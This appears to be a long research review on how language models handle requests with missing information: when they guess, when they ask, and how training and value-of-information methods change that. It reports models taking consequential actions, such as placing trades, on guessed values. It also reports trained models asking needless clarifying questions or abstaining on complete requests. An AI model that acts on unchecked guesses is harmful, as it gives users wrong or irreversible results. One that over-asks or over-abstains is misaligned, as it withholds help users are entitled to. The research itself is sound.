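Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, give an example of a missing detail with an obvious default. It comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use in which some conversations appear twice, once complete and once with a piece of information or a tool removed. They examined 231 of these pairs by hand and found eight in which the supposedly incomplete request had no real gap. One request lacked a user ID, but the user was already logged in to the account with that ID. A model would be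 right to use that ID, since asking for it would waste the user's time.

One harmful omission occurs in the translation service when a user wants their name translated but does not give it. The model translates the words "my name" instead. The tool returns a correct translation of the wrong text, so there is no error message. No default could have helped, because each name needs a different result.

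The courier's route shows how a missing fact can leave the result unchanged. Going west first is a best route whether or not the courier returns to the depot, so a model that gives this route is correct even if it chose it without accounting for the return trip.

It can be hard to tell from a score whether an omission was harmless. In another of the masked tool requests, the user asks "How is the stock performance today?" without naming a company. The researchers say a model may take this to mean the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and they count the result as an unexpected success. That answer would suit someone asking about the market in general, but if the complete request named a company, as their description implies, the user would have received the wrong figure. In AM-Bench, the set of longer agent tasks, Huang and colleagues found that omitting or blurring constraints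 barely changed how often agents finished, but made them break the rules far more often.

The loss also depends on what the model does with its guess. Buying the wrong shares may be harder to correct than looking up the wrong share price. Liu and Han therefore looked only at actions that change something, such as placing an order or moving a file. After removing the eight faulty pairs, they had 223 pairs in which the complete request called for such an action. The incomplete request lacked a value in 107 of these pairs and a necessary tool in the other 116.

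Seven recent models attempted an action of this kind 83% to 98% of the time when given the complete request. When given the incomplete one, GPT-5.4 still did so 22% of the time, and the other six models did so 33% to 48% of the time. GPT-5.4 went ahead in 11.4% of a broader set of 184 requests that lacked only a value, but that set includes requests that called only for a lookup. Some of the attempts on incomplete requests were reasonable, since a model can sometimes reach the same result with a different tool or carry out another part of the request that doesn't depend on the missing information.

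The leaderboard does not grade the step with the missing information, so its score does not reflect much of this behaviour. A bad guess lowers the score only if it makes a later step fail. GPT-5.4 attempted an action at the incomplete step in 16.4% of the tasks it passed. In one task, the user asks to buy shares without saying which. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max checked the account balance and the user's list of favourite shares, then replied that the share symbol was missing and that it should not guess for a trade it could not reverse.

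## Why do models assume instead of asking, and can training change that?

Qwen3.8-Max detected that the share symbol was missing and did not trade. A model can also detect a gap and fail to adjust its behavior, because detection and response are separate abilities. Studies that measure them separately find that models are often weak at both.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared the two abilities in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the Google queries that Min and colleagues annotated. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous, sometimes because the question omits a year or a place.

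In the first of three settings, the models answered the questions and the researchers scored the answers. In the second, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, GPT-5 nano sorted the responses from the first setting into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions.

Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when answering, even the Claude models, which asked most often, asked a clarifying question for at most 5% of them. Supplying Wikipedia passages with the question made the models ask even less often.

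These figures may overstate how well the models detected ambiguity. Several labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones. In the first setting, the models were also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a problem that lacks a necessary number has no definite answer. For *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 1,311 incomplete problems by deleting the goal or one premise from problems in two public collections. One original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed of 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Deleting the goal leaves only a statement of the speed, while deleting the premise leaves a request to convert a speed that isn't given.

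The team tested five reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. When given only the problem, the models asked for information in about 26% of cases with a missing premise and 16% with a missing goal, averaged over models and collections. When the prompt told them to ask if they needed information, both rates rose to about 50%.

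DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus show their reasoning, so researchers could examine it in cases where the models failed to ask. When a premise was missing, the models recognised the need to ask in 19% to 28% of these failures. In one trace, the model concluded that it was best to request more details and drafted a question, but then gave a final answer. These percentages may be too low, because the judge read only the first ten steps of long traces. When the goal was missing, the models recognised the need to ask in at most 5% of failures, and in over 90% they made up a goal.

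Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how much each ability contributes. They gave two open reasoning models incomplete questions, mostly in mathematics, science, history and medicine. A model abstains if it declines to commit to an answer, for example by stating that it needs more information. Another model read the reasoning for signs that the tested model had noticed the gap. People who checked 200 abstentions found that the model had noticed the gap every time, so

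share abstaining = share noticing × share of those that then abstain

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed that information was missing in 45.3% of the questions and abstained on 41.1% of those, or 18.6% of all the questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed in 52.9% and abstained on 40.0% of those, or about 21% of the total. If the DeepSeek model had abstained every time it noticed, it would still have answered more than half of the questions without enough information.

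### Why training may discourage questions

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggested in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that models learn to assume rather than ask because of how people rate their replies. GPT-4 usually gave a direct answer even when a request lacked something crucial. Such requests are common, and a classifier labeled about 24% of 600 queries from a public collection of chats as lacking at least one important fact.

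Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through preference training. A rater picks the better of two replies to a request, and training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. The rating usually covers only the next reply, so the rater compares an answer that looks finished with a question that hasn't solved anything yet, and never sees how much better the answer would have been after the question. The rater is also usually not the person who made the request, and may not realise that the answer depends on a wrong guess.

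Suppose seven in ten shop owners who request a courier route want the courier to return to the depot. A rater who assumes this will prefer a response that gives a round-trip route to one that asks whether the courier should return. That route is wrong for three owners in ten, whereas a model that asked could give all ten the right one.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing how replies are scored can reverse the preference for assuming over asking. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't request. The other first asks about the user's requirements. The code scored higher when only the helpfulness of the single reply was measured, but the question scored higher when the next two or three turns of the conversation were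 included.

Automatic grading can have the same effect. If a program checks only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a model gets no credit for asking a question but full credit for a lucky guess.

### Tests of this explanation

Herlihy and colleagues offered their account as a conjecture. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports a more direct test with a small open model, Mistral 7B. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and then preference training, saving ten versions of the model during each stage. Each version wrote the supporter's messages in 100 emotional-support conversations, and the researchers checked whether it asked clarifying questions in the same places as the human supporters.

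Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect, but during preference training, agreement with the humans fell as the number of training steps rose, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifying questions. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones, which may explain the decline.

However, the preferences were synthetic, so they are not direct evidence of what human raters like. The preference-trained model asked clarifying questions in 0.9% of its messages, compared with 0.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that preference training made the model worse at choosing when to ask, but not that it made the model ask less often.

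*AbstentionBench* (2025) links other stages of training to the problem as well. It tested Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions whose context lacked a key detail, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. But both it and preference training tended to improve abstention on most other kinds of unanswerable question. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers a model tries that score well, then reduced abstention. Its rewards came from mathematics problems and instructions with checkable results.

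Gu and colleagues tested whether they could change this behaviour by rewarding their two models for abstaining on incomplete problems and solving complete ones. Abstention rose from 19% to 53% in the DeepSeek model and from 21% to 64% in the Qwen model. But prompting the untrained models to check first whether they had all the necessary information raised abstention about as much, to 53% and 66%, so the models could already abstain much more often than they normally did.

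These experiments suggest that training affects whether models ask, but they do not show that human ratings in particular are the cause. Most of them used small or older models, but Liu and Han's tests on incomplete requests showed that newer models still tend to assume instead of asking.

### Training models to ask or abstain

One remedy is to train the model on good examples. Huang, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10,800 replies from DeepSeek-R1, which were either correct solutions to complete problems or requests for the information missing from incomplete ones. The trained model asked clarifying questions about 78% of the problems with a missing premise and at least 95% of those with a missing goal.

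When the examples also included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate for missing premises fell to 57%. But the model solved 81% of the complete problems in the easier collection, up from 73% when it learned from the final replies alone. The long reasoning that helps a model solve a problem may also make it more likely to work around a missing premise.

Gu and colleagues trained their models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model earns reward for stating a verdict in the required form, acting in line with that verdict, and getting the right result. It loses a point for abstaining on a complete problem. A small extra term favours shorter replies when the model fails to abstain, to discourage it from continuing to reason after detecting that information is missing.

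After this training, both models abstained on over 99% of the incomplete questions where they detected the gap. The DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of all incomplete questions and the Qwen model on 72.4%. Almost all the remaining failures came from gaps the models did not detect. The Qwen model detected about 73% of gaps, no more than with the prompt alone.

However, the training reduced accuracy on complete questions from 92% to 87% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a similar method that also rewards the model for correctly stating what is missing. Abstention, explanations of what was missing and accuracy on answerable questions all improved during that training.

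### Rewarding a question for the answer it leads to

Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but the user still needs the right one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore score a clarifying question by the answers it makes possible. Suppose a request has k possible correct answers, depending on what the user meant. A simulated user stands for each one and replies to the question accordingly. If yᵢ is the answer that user i wants and ŷᵢ is the answer the model gives after the reply, the question scores

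(1/k) · Σ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where match is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. Asking the shop owner whether the courier returns scores 1 if it leads to the right route in both cases. A question about the courier's name leaves the model guessing, so it scores only ½. A direct answer also scores ½, because it suits only one of the two users. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.

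The method is biased because it counts each distinct answer equally, however few people want it. In the courier example, a round trip scores ½ whether five or nine in ten owners want it, so the reward undervalues a default that suits almost everyone.

The team used questions from AmbigQA and the larger set of Google queries it came from. GPT-4 wrote about 8,800 example questions for the models to imitate. Each model then generated six clarifying questions per query, and preference training favoured the higher-scoring ones. For comparison, the team repeated the preference training with an existing reward model that judges only a single reply. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the reference answers, with 100 for a perfect match.

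| Model | Answers at once | Asks, after imitation | Asks, single-reply reward | Asks, later-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

All three models scored 4 to 6 points higher when the reward was based on the later answer rather than the single reply. This supports the idea that judging one reply at a time misses much of the value of asking a question.

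The gain over answering at once may be partly artificial. Llama 3's score also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one answer, where the model should not need clarification. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The team rejected replies that contained it word for word, but other replies could still have included hints.

These versions ask a question every time. When the team trained Llama 2 to choose between asking and answering, it learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask. It asked questions about 56% of the queries and scored 24.3. Its choices agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate.

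### Learning from simulated conversations

*STaR-GATE* (2024) was an early attempt to teach questioning through practice. A model holds conversations with simulated users and then trains on the ones that led to good results. Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM extends the idea to longer tasks. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is an average over these possible futures:

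average of (success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity)

The length penalty covers the text the user has to read and write. Another language model rates interactivity, so engaging the user earns a reward even if it does not improve the result.

CollabLLM trained Llama 3.1 8B to edit documents, write code and solve difficult mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. In the main version, accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. With only a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, the untrained model reached 12.5% and 11.0%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut writing time by 10.4%.

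A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with a method called CIGAsk, which scores each question separately. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability P of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

value of the question = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

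If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3 before adding it to the reward for the final answer. When the team instead used the model being trained to make these estimates, the standard shifted as the model changed, and the model learned to ask for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions.

A second term teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing extra for not asking.

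The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables. One asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, without specifying 2018 or 2019. An untrained model asked the user to "provide more context" and got nothing useful from the reply. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. The next table shows how each part of the reward affected Qwen2.5-7B's score, where 100 is again perfect.

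| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and value of each question | 73.6 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and timing | 74.4 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 79.5 | 87% | 26% |

In the first row, the model could talk to a simulated user and was rewarded only after the conversation, but it still hardly ever asked. Before this training, it never asked on the test questions. A model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking raises its reward, so extending the reward over a whole conversation may not be enough. The timing bonus avoids this problem, but it needs training data that labels each question as clear or ambiguous, and the results come from a single training run.

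### A reward for software tasks

In April 2026, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) described CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before a separate agent starts to fix a fault in a program. Running the agent to score every set of questions would take too much computation, so they reward four properties that they expect to lead to success:

- the questions do not request information already in the description;
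- they are specific to the fault and do not repeat one another;
- the user can answer them;
- they target information that matters for fixing the fault.

Each property contributes a quarter of the reward. The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise the model could earn credit for "answerable" questions by asking about facts the user has already given.

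To decide which information matters, the researchers removed different kinds of detail from real bug reports and measured how often an agent still succeeded. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, appeared to matter most, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B to imitate 3,000 examples and used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports.

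The test of CLARITI used 250 incomplete reports and a simulated user who had the full version of each. The same agent, built on Seed OSS 36B, wrote the code every time.

| Source of questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the success lost to the missing information. It succeeded on only three more reports than GPT-5, so its clearer advantage is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. Imitation alone raised success only to 24.2%. Removing the reward for answerable questions left success at 24.4%, which suggests that questions the user cannot answer help little.

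Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as GPT-5's. A question counted as answerable only if the full report contained the requested fact and the incomplete one did not. A real user might know more than the full report contains, or less.

### Needless questions and sensible defaults

Training that makes models ask or abstain more often when information is missing usually also makes them ask or abstain more often when nothing is missing. The next table shows results for three methods, which can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ.

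| Model and method | Information missing: before → after | Information sufficient: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CollabLLM (asks) | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CIGAsk (asks) | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Gu and colleagues (abstains) | 19% → 89% | 0% → 8% |

All three methods made the models more selective, because the rate of asking rose more for ambiguous requests than for clear ones. But needless questions can still outnumber useful ones when most requests are clear. About 16% of the financial questions used with CIGAsk are ambiguous. Given 1,000 such questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

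A low rate of asking doesn't prove good judgement. Li and colleagues report that their model asked about only 9.4% of a separate sample of Google queries, and they treat this as restraint. But Min and colleagues found that over half of such queries were ambiguous, so the model may have missed many ambiguous ones.

Prompts often cause needless questions too. When Li and colleagues let untrained Qwen2.5-7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear financial questions but only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask only about important factors the user had not specified. When a request lacked most of its details, GPT-4 tended to respond with more than three questions at once.

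Training can also teach a model to stop asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests systems that must work out which object a person means, sometimes by asking several questions. A system trained by imitation asked the right number of questions in 89% of the cases that needed two and 67% of those that needed three. A system trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, did so in 65% and 34%, although its average reward was close to the first system's. Average reward can obscure this failure if most cases need fewer questions.

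Answering even a useful question takes effort, and Herlihy and colleagues note that some users may not find the better response worth it. A model can spare them that effort by assuming a sensible default.

People also often rely on defaults instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person gives another building instructions. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous phrases such as "the same thing" and usually acted on their best guess. Some misunderstandings surfaced only later, after the builder had started work.

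## How can a system decide what to ask and when to stop?

The builders were right to guess if their mistakes were rare or easy to undo. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, turns this judgement into a calculation known as the value of information, which dates from the 1960s. The net value of a clarifying question is

expected loss without asking − expected loss after the reply − cost of asking

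If the model doesn't ask, the expected loss is that of acting on its best guess. Suppose that guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, an error means a loss of 100 for the user, and a question means a loss of 5 in time and annoyance. If the answer is certain to settle the matter, asking replaces an expected loss of 30 with a loss of 5, which saves the user 25 on average. If the guess has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss without asking is 2, so asking would leave the user worse off by 3 on average and the model should act on its guess.

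With these values, the model should ask when the chance of error is above 5%. If the penalty for an error were only 10, the threshold would be 50%. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" is therefore right only when the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for asking a question.

The user's reply may also fail to answer the question. If half of all users don't know the answer, the expected loss after the reply is 15 instead of 0, so asking saves 10 instead of 25.

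### Putting the calculation into practice

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the quantities in this calculation during a conversation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and writes a few candidate questions. For each question, it predicts the possible replies and works out how good its best action would be after each. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities and repeats. When no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

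One test mixed two guessing games with yes-or-no questions. The model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose a patient with one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In one pair of games, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. Using the value calculation, the model stopped after eight questions about the animal, when it was 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. Under a rule that required 90% confidence, it asked 17 questions and gave the same answer. With the patient, the model stopped after nine questions under the 90% rule and made the wrong diagnosis, while the value calculation justified four more questions and led to the right one.

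The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores across both games after subtracting a penalty for its questions. The team compared the method with several simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions, and picked the best rule for each penalty after seeing the results.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
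| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The method beat rules tuned with hindsight at the three lower penalties for asking, but at the highest penalty it did worse than asking nothing. With accurate estimates, this should not happen on average because the model can always decline to ask, so it must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes were more serious.

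### Uncertainty that does not affect the result

Many systems choose questions by how much the reply should reduce uncertainty, without considering what the user gains. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the entropy in bits is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A question's information gain is the expected fall in entropy after a reply.

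For the courier with one customer on each side of the depot, going west first is an optimal route whether or not the courier must return. If there is a 70% chance that the courier must return, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and asking about the return removes all of it. But the answer doesn't change the route, so the question is useful only if the owner also wants to know the distance.

One way to avoid idle questions is to count only uncertainty about what the user wants, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does for agents that use software tools. This would rule out a question about the colour of the van but not the question about returning, because returning is part of what the owner wants even when it doesn't affect the route.

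*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. In their method, REVOIR, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then drafts five questions, predicts the reply to each question under each guess, and grades the answer it could give afterwards. REVOIR asks the best question if its value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of answering at once. The team also built an otherwise identical version that rewards lower entropy instead of a better answer.

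They tested both on ambiguous queries from the AmbigQA collection, with a simulated user. Messages incur a penalty only beyond a word limit, so a higher limit reduces the penalty for asking questions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with answers scored from 0 to 1.

| Word limit (model / user) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: score | Information gain: questions | Information gain: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
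| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.2 | 0.550 | 8.2 | 0.529 |

As the penalty for asking questions fell, the information-gain version asked many more of them, but its answers did not clearly improve. The differences in score are small, though the possible range is also narrow, because models that answered immediately scored about 0.50 to 0.56 and one that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.62. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also asked fewer questions than the entropy-based methods and scored similarly.

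Extra reasoning did not make the calculation unnecessary. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above "low", and its answers did not improve consistently.

The team also tried REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the person's preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points, but only when it had the examples. Without them, it matched that agent while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

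### When a correction costs less than a question

The calculation changes if the user can catch a wrong answer before acting on it. Suppose the shop owner checks the courier's route on a map, and sending back a bad one loses 10 in time instead of the 100 lost on a wasted trip. With a 30% chance of error, going ahead loses 3 on average, less than the 5 lost by asking a question. The model should produce the route and wait for a correction.

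That depends on the owner spotting the mistake. If the owner catches only half of the wrong routes, the average loss from going ahead rises to 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 16.5, and the model should ask first.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated user correct answers that missed the point. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections also fell, while the other methods' totals rose. The information-gain version had the highest score, 0.58, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, whereas REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6.

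The simulated user's instructions included the true intention, so it could easily recognise an answer to a different question. People who judged a sample of the same answers agreed with its decision to accept or reject in 72 of 89 cases.

### Estimating what the user might mean

All these calculations need probabilities for what the user might have meant. Asking a model how sure it is of its answer mixes doubt about the fact itself with doubt about which fact the user wants, and the user's reply resolves only the second.

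*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how unclear a request is with a method called Intent-Sim. The model first writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times, with some randomness. A second, smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Each group represents a possible intention, and its share of the answers serves as that intention's probability. Higher entropy across these probabilities indicates a less clear request.

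One request was "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asked whether the user meant awards she had won or nominations she had received. In the simulated replies, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The model can make this estimate without knowing how many awards she won or how many nominations she received.

Those shares can also go into the value calculation. Answering with the number of awards won has an estimated 20% chance of being wrong, so a question is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be more than five times as bad as having to ask. Entropy alone can't determine whether to ask, because it is 0.72 bits whether the number is for a pub quiz or an obituary, even though an error matters more in an obituary.

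The tests used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each method could pick a limited share of requests to clarify, and GPT-3.5 supplied a suitable question and reply for each one picked. Clarifying every question in the question-answering test raised GPT-3's score from 51.8% to 61.8%. When Intent-Sim chose 30% of the questions, GPT-3 got 49% of that gain, compared with the 30% expected from choosing at random. But a simpler method that measured disagreement among GPT-3's answers did equally well.

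The corresponding figure was 37% for the larger Llama 2 model and 26% for the smaller one, which is worse than chance. Intent-Sim was the best of the four methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but none of the methods reliably identified the requests that clarification would help. Given one request that clarification would help and one that it would not, Intent-Sim ranked them correctly between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

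These are old models, and newer ones may simulate users better, but that would not necessarily remove two weaknesses in the method. The shares describe what the model expects users to mean, which can differ from what they do mean. The estimate also depends on the first question. If the model asks about the wrong detail, the replies measure uncertainty about that detail, and the information the task needs is still missing.

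### Finding the one fact that matters

Once a system knows that something is missing, it has to work out which fact to ask for. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, test this with problems that a single additional fact would solve. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many are left. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, the problem is

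y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The only useful question is about x₀. In every QuestBench problem that needs a question, learning one missing fact is enough to determine the answer. The model chooses from a list of questions, so the researchers can check its choice without judging how a question is worded.

The test covers four kinds of problem: school mathematics in words, school mathematics as equations, logic, and planning. In the logic problems, the model is given rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and must determine whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, it must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they start. Some planning problems need no question, and the list includes that option.

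The table shows how often each model chose correctly when given no examples or instructions to reason step by step. The last row shows the result for an ordinary search program that works backwards from the goal for up to ten steps.

| System | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
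| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics problems had an average of only 3.5 variables to ask about, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. The team ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025. Nobody appears to have published QuestBench scores for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger at mathematics and logic, so the table is best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

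Li and colleagues tested whether the models were bad at choosing questions or just bad at the problems. They restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. In planning, this raised Gemini's score from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it still chose the wrong question on nearly half of the problems it could solve when complete. In logic, the scores hardly changed, but that comparison is weaker because the complete problems have true-or-false answers and a model passed the filter if it got just one version right. Gemini passed on all 1,150 logic problems, so the filter removed none.

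The search program did so well because it received the variables and rules in a form it could process. Finding the missing fact is then mechanical, at least for problems of this size. A person's brief doesn't come in that form, and converting it can introduce errors before the search begins.

### When one fact is not enough

Real briefs often lack several facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) extends the same definitions to problems whose smallest sufficient set contains k facts, which the system must obtain over several turns. The number k is defined before anyone replies, but a particular answer can reduce how many facts the system needs.

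Suppose a shop delivers free only to members who spend more than $50, and the model knows neither whether the customer is a member nor how much they spent. The problem has k = 2, but if the customer says they aren't a member, the model doesn't need to ask how much they spent. After each answer, the system should therefore check whether it can stop.

This example also shows a weakness in both REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method, which look only one question ahead. Say each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, and the penalty is 100 for a wrong charge and 5 for a question. Assuming that delivery is not free is wrong 25% of the time, so the expected penalty is 25. If the model asks about membership, half of the customers say no and the penalty for a wrong charge is zero. The other half say yes, which leaves a 50% chance of error and an expected penalty of 50. The average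 is still 25, even before adding the penalty for asking, so the question seems to have no benefit and the model stops.

Yet asking about membership, and then about the amount only if the answer is yes, costs 7.5 on average and removes the whole loss of 25. A system has to plan two questions ahead to find this strategy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't look that far ahead, but doing so takes much more computation.

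### SAILOR: asking for missing numbers

Optimisation software can show how much a missing number affects the result. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, use this in a system that asks for numbers absent from a brief. One of their examples begins with a complete description of a factory:

- it has 50 skilled workers, each of whom makes 10 kg of food I or 6 kg of food II per hour;
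- a worker earns 360 yuan for a 40-hour week, or 540 yuan for a 60-hour week with overtime;
- late delivery costs 0.5 yuan per kilogram for food I and 0.6 for food II.

To create the brief, they masked every number except the 0.5 and smoothed the wording. The brief still mentions the number of workers, the production rate and penalty for each food, and the lengths of a normal and a longer working week, but doesn't give their values. It also keeps the rules that connect these quantities.

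Guessing these values is risky. In the original, overtime costs the same 9 yuan per hour as normal work. A model that assumed the usual time and a half for the extra 20 hours would put the weekly wage with overtime at 630 yuan instead of 540. The program would still run, but it would overstate the cost of overtime.

SAILOR works in a loop:

1. **Translate.** A language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, turns the brief into a Python program for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and lists the numbers it had to guess.
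2. **Flag.** The system extracts every number from the program and compares it with the brief. A number that appears in the text is known, and one that doesn't is a guess. The comparison recognises that "40" and "40.0" are equal but misses "forty".
3. **Hold a belief.** Each guess gets a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the guessed value, with a range from one-hundredth of that value to 100 times it.
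4. **Measure importance.** The system varies each guess across its range, solves the problem again and records how the result changes. It combines the change in the best achievable cost or profit with three other signs of influence into a score s between 0 and 1.
5. **Choose a question.** It can ask for the value directly, ask whether the value is above a threshold, or ask the user to confirm an estimate.
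6. **Update.** It writes the answer into the program, solves the problem again and recalculates the importance of the remaining guesses. The language model may also revise those guesses in light of the answer.

If a guess has standard deviation σ, its entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²). The score of a question is

expected fall in entropy × (0.5 + 0.5·s)

A number with no effect on the result therefore keeps half its score. SAILOR may ask about it later but doesn't drop it. The entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Restating a wage in fen (hundredths of a yuan) raises its entropy, even though the wage is no less certain.

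SAILOR's question loop ends when every guess is settled, when the total entropy falls below a set level, after five rounds without progress, or after 30 questions. SAILOR has a rule for ordering its questions, but it does not compare the benefit of asking another one with the effort of answering it.

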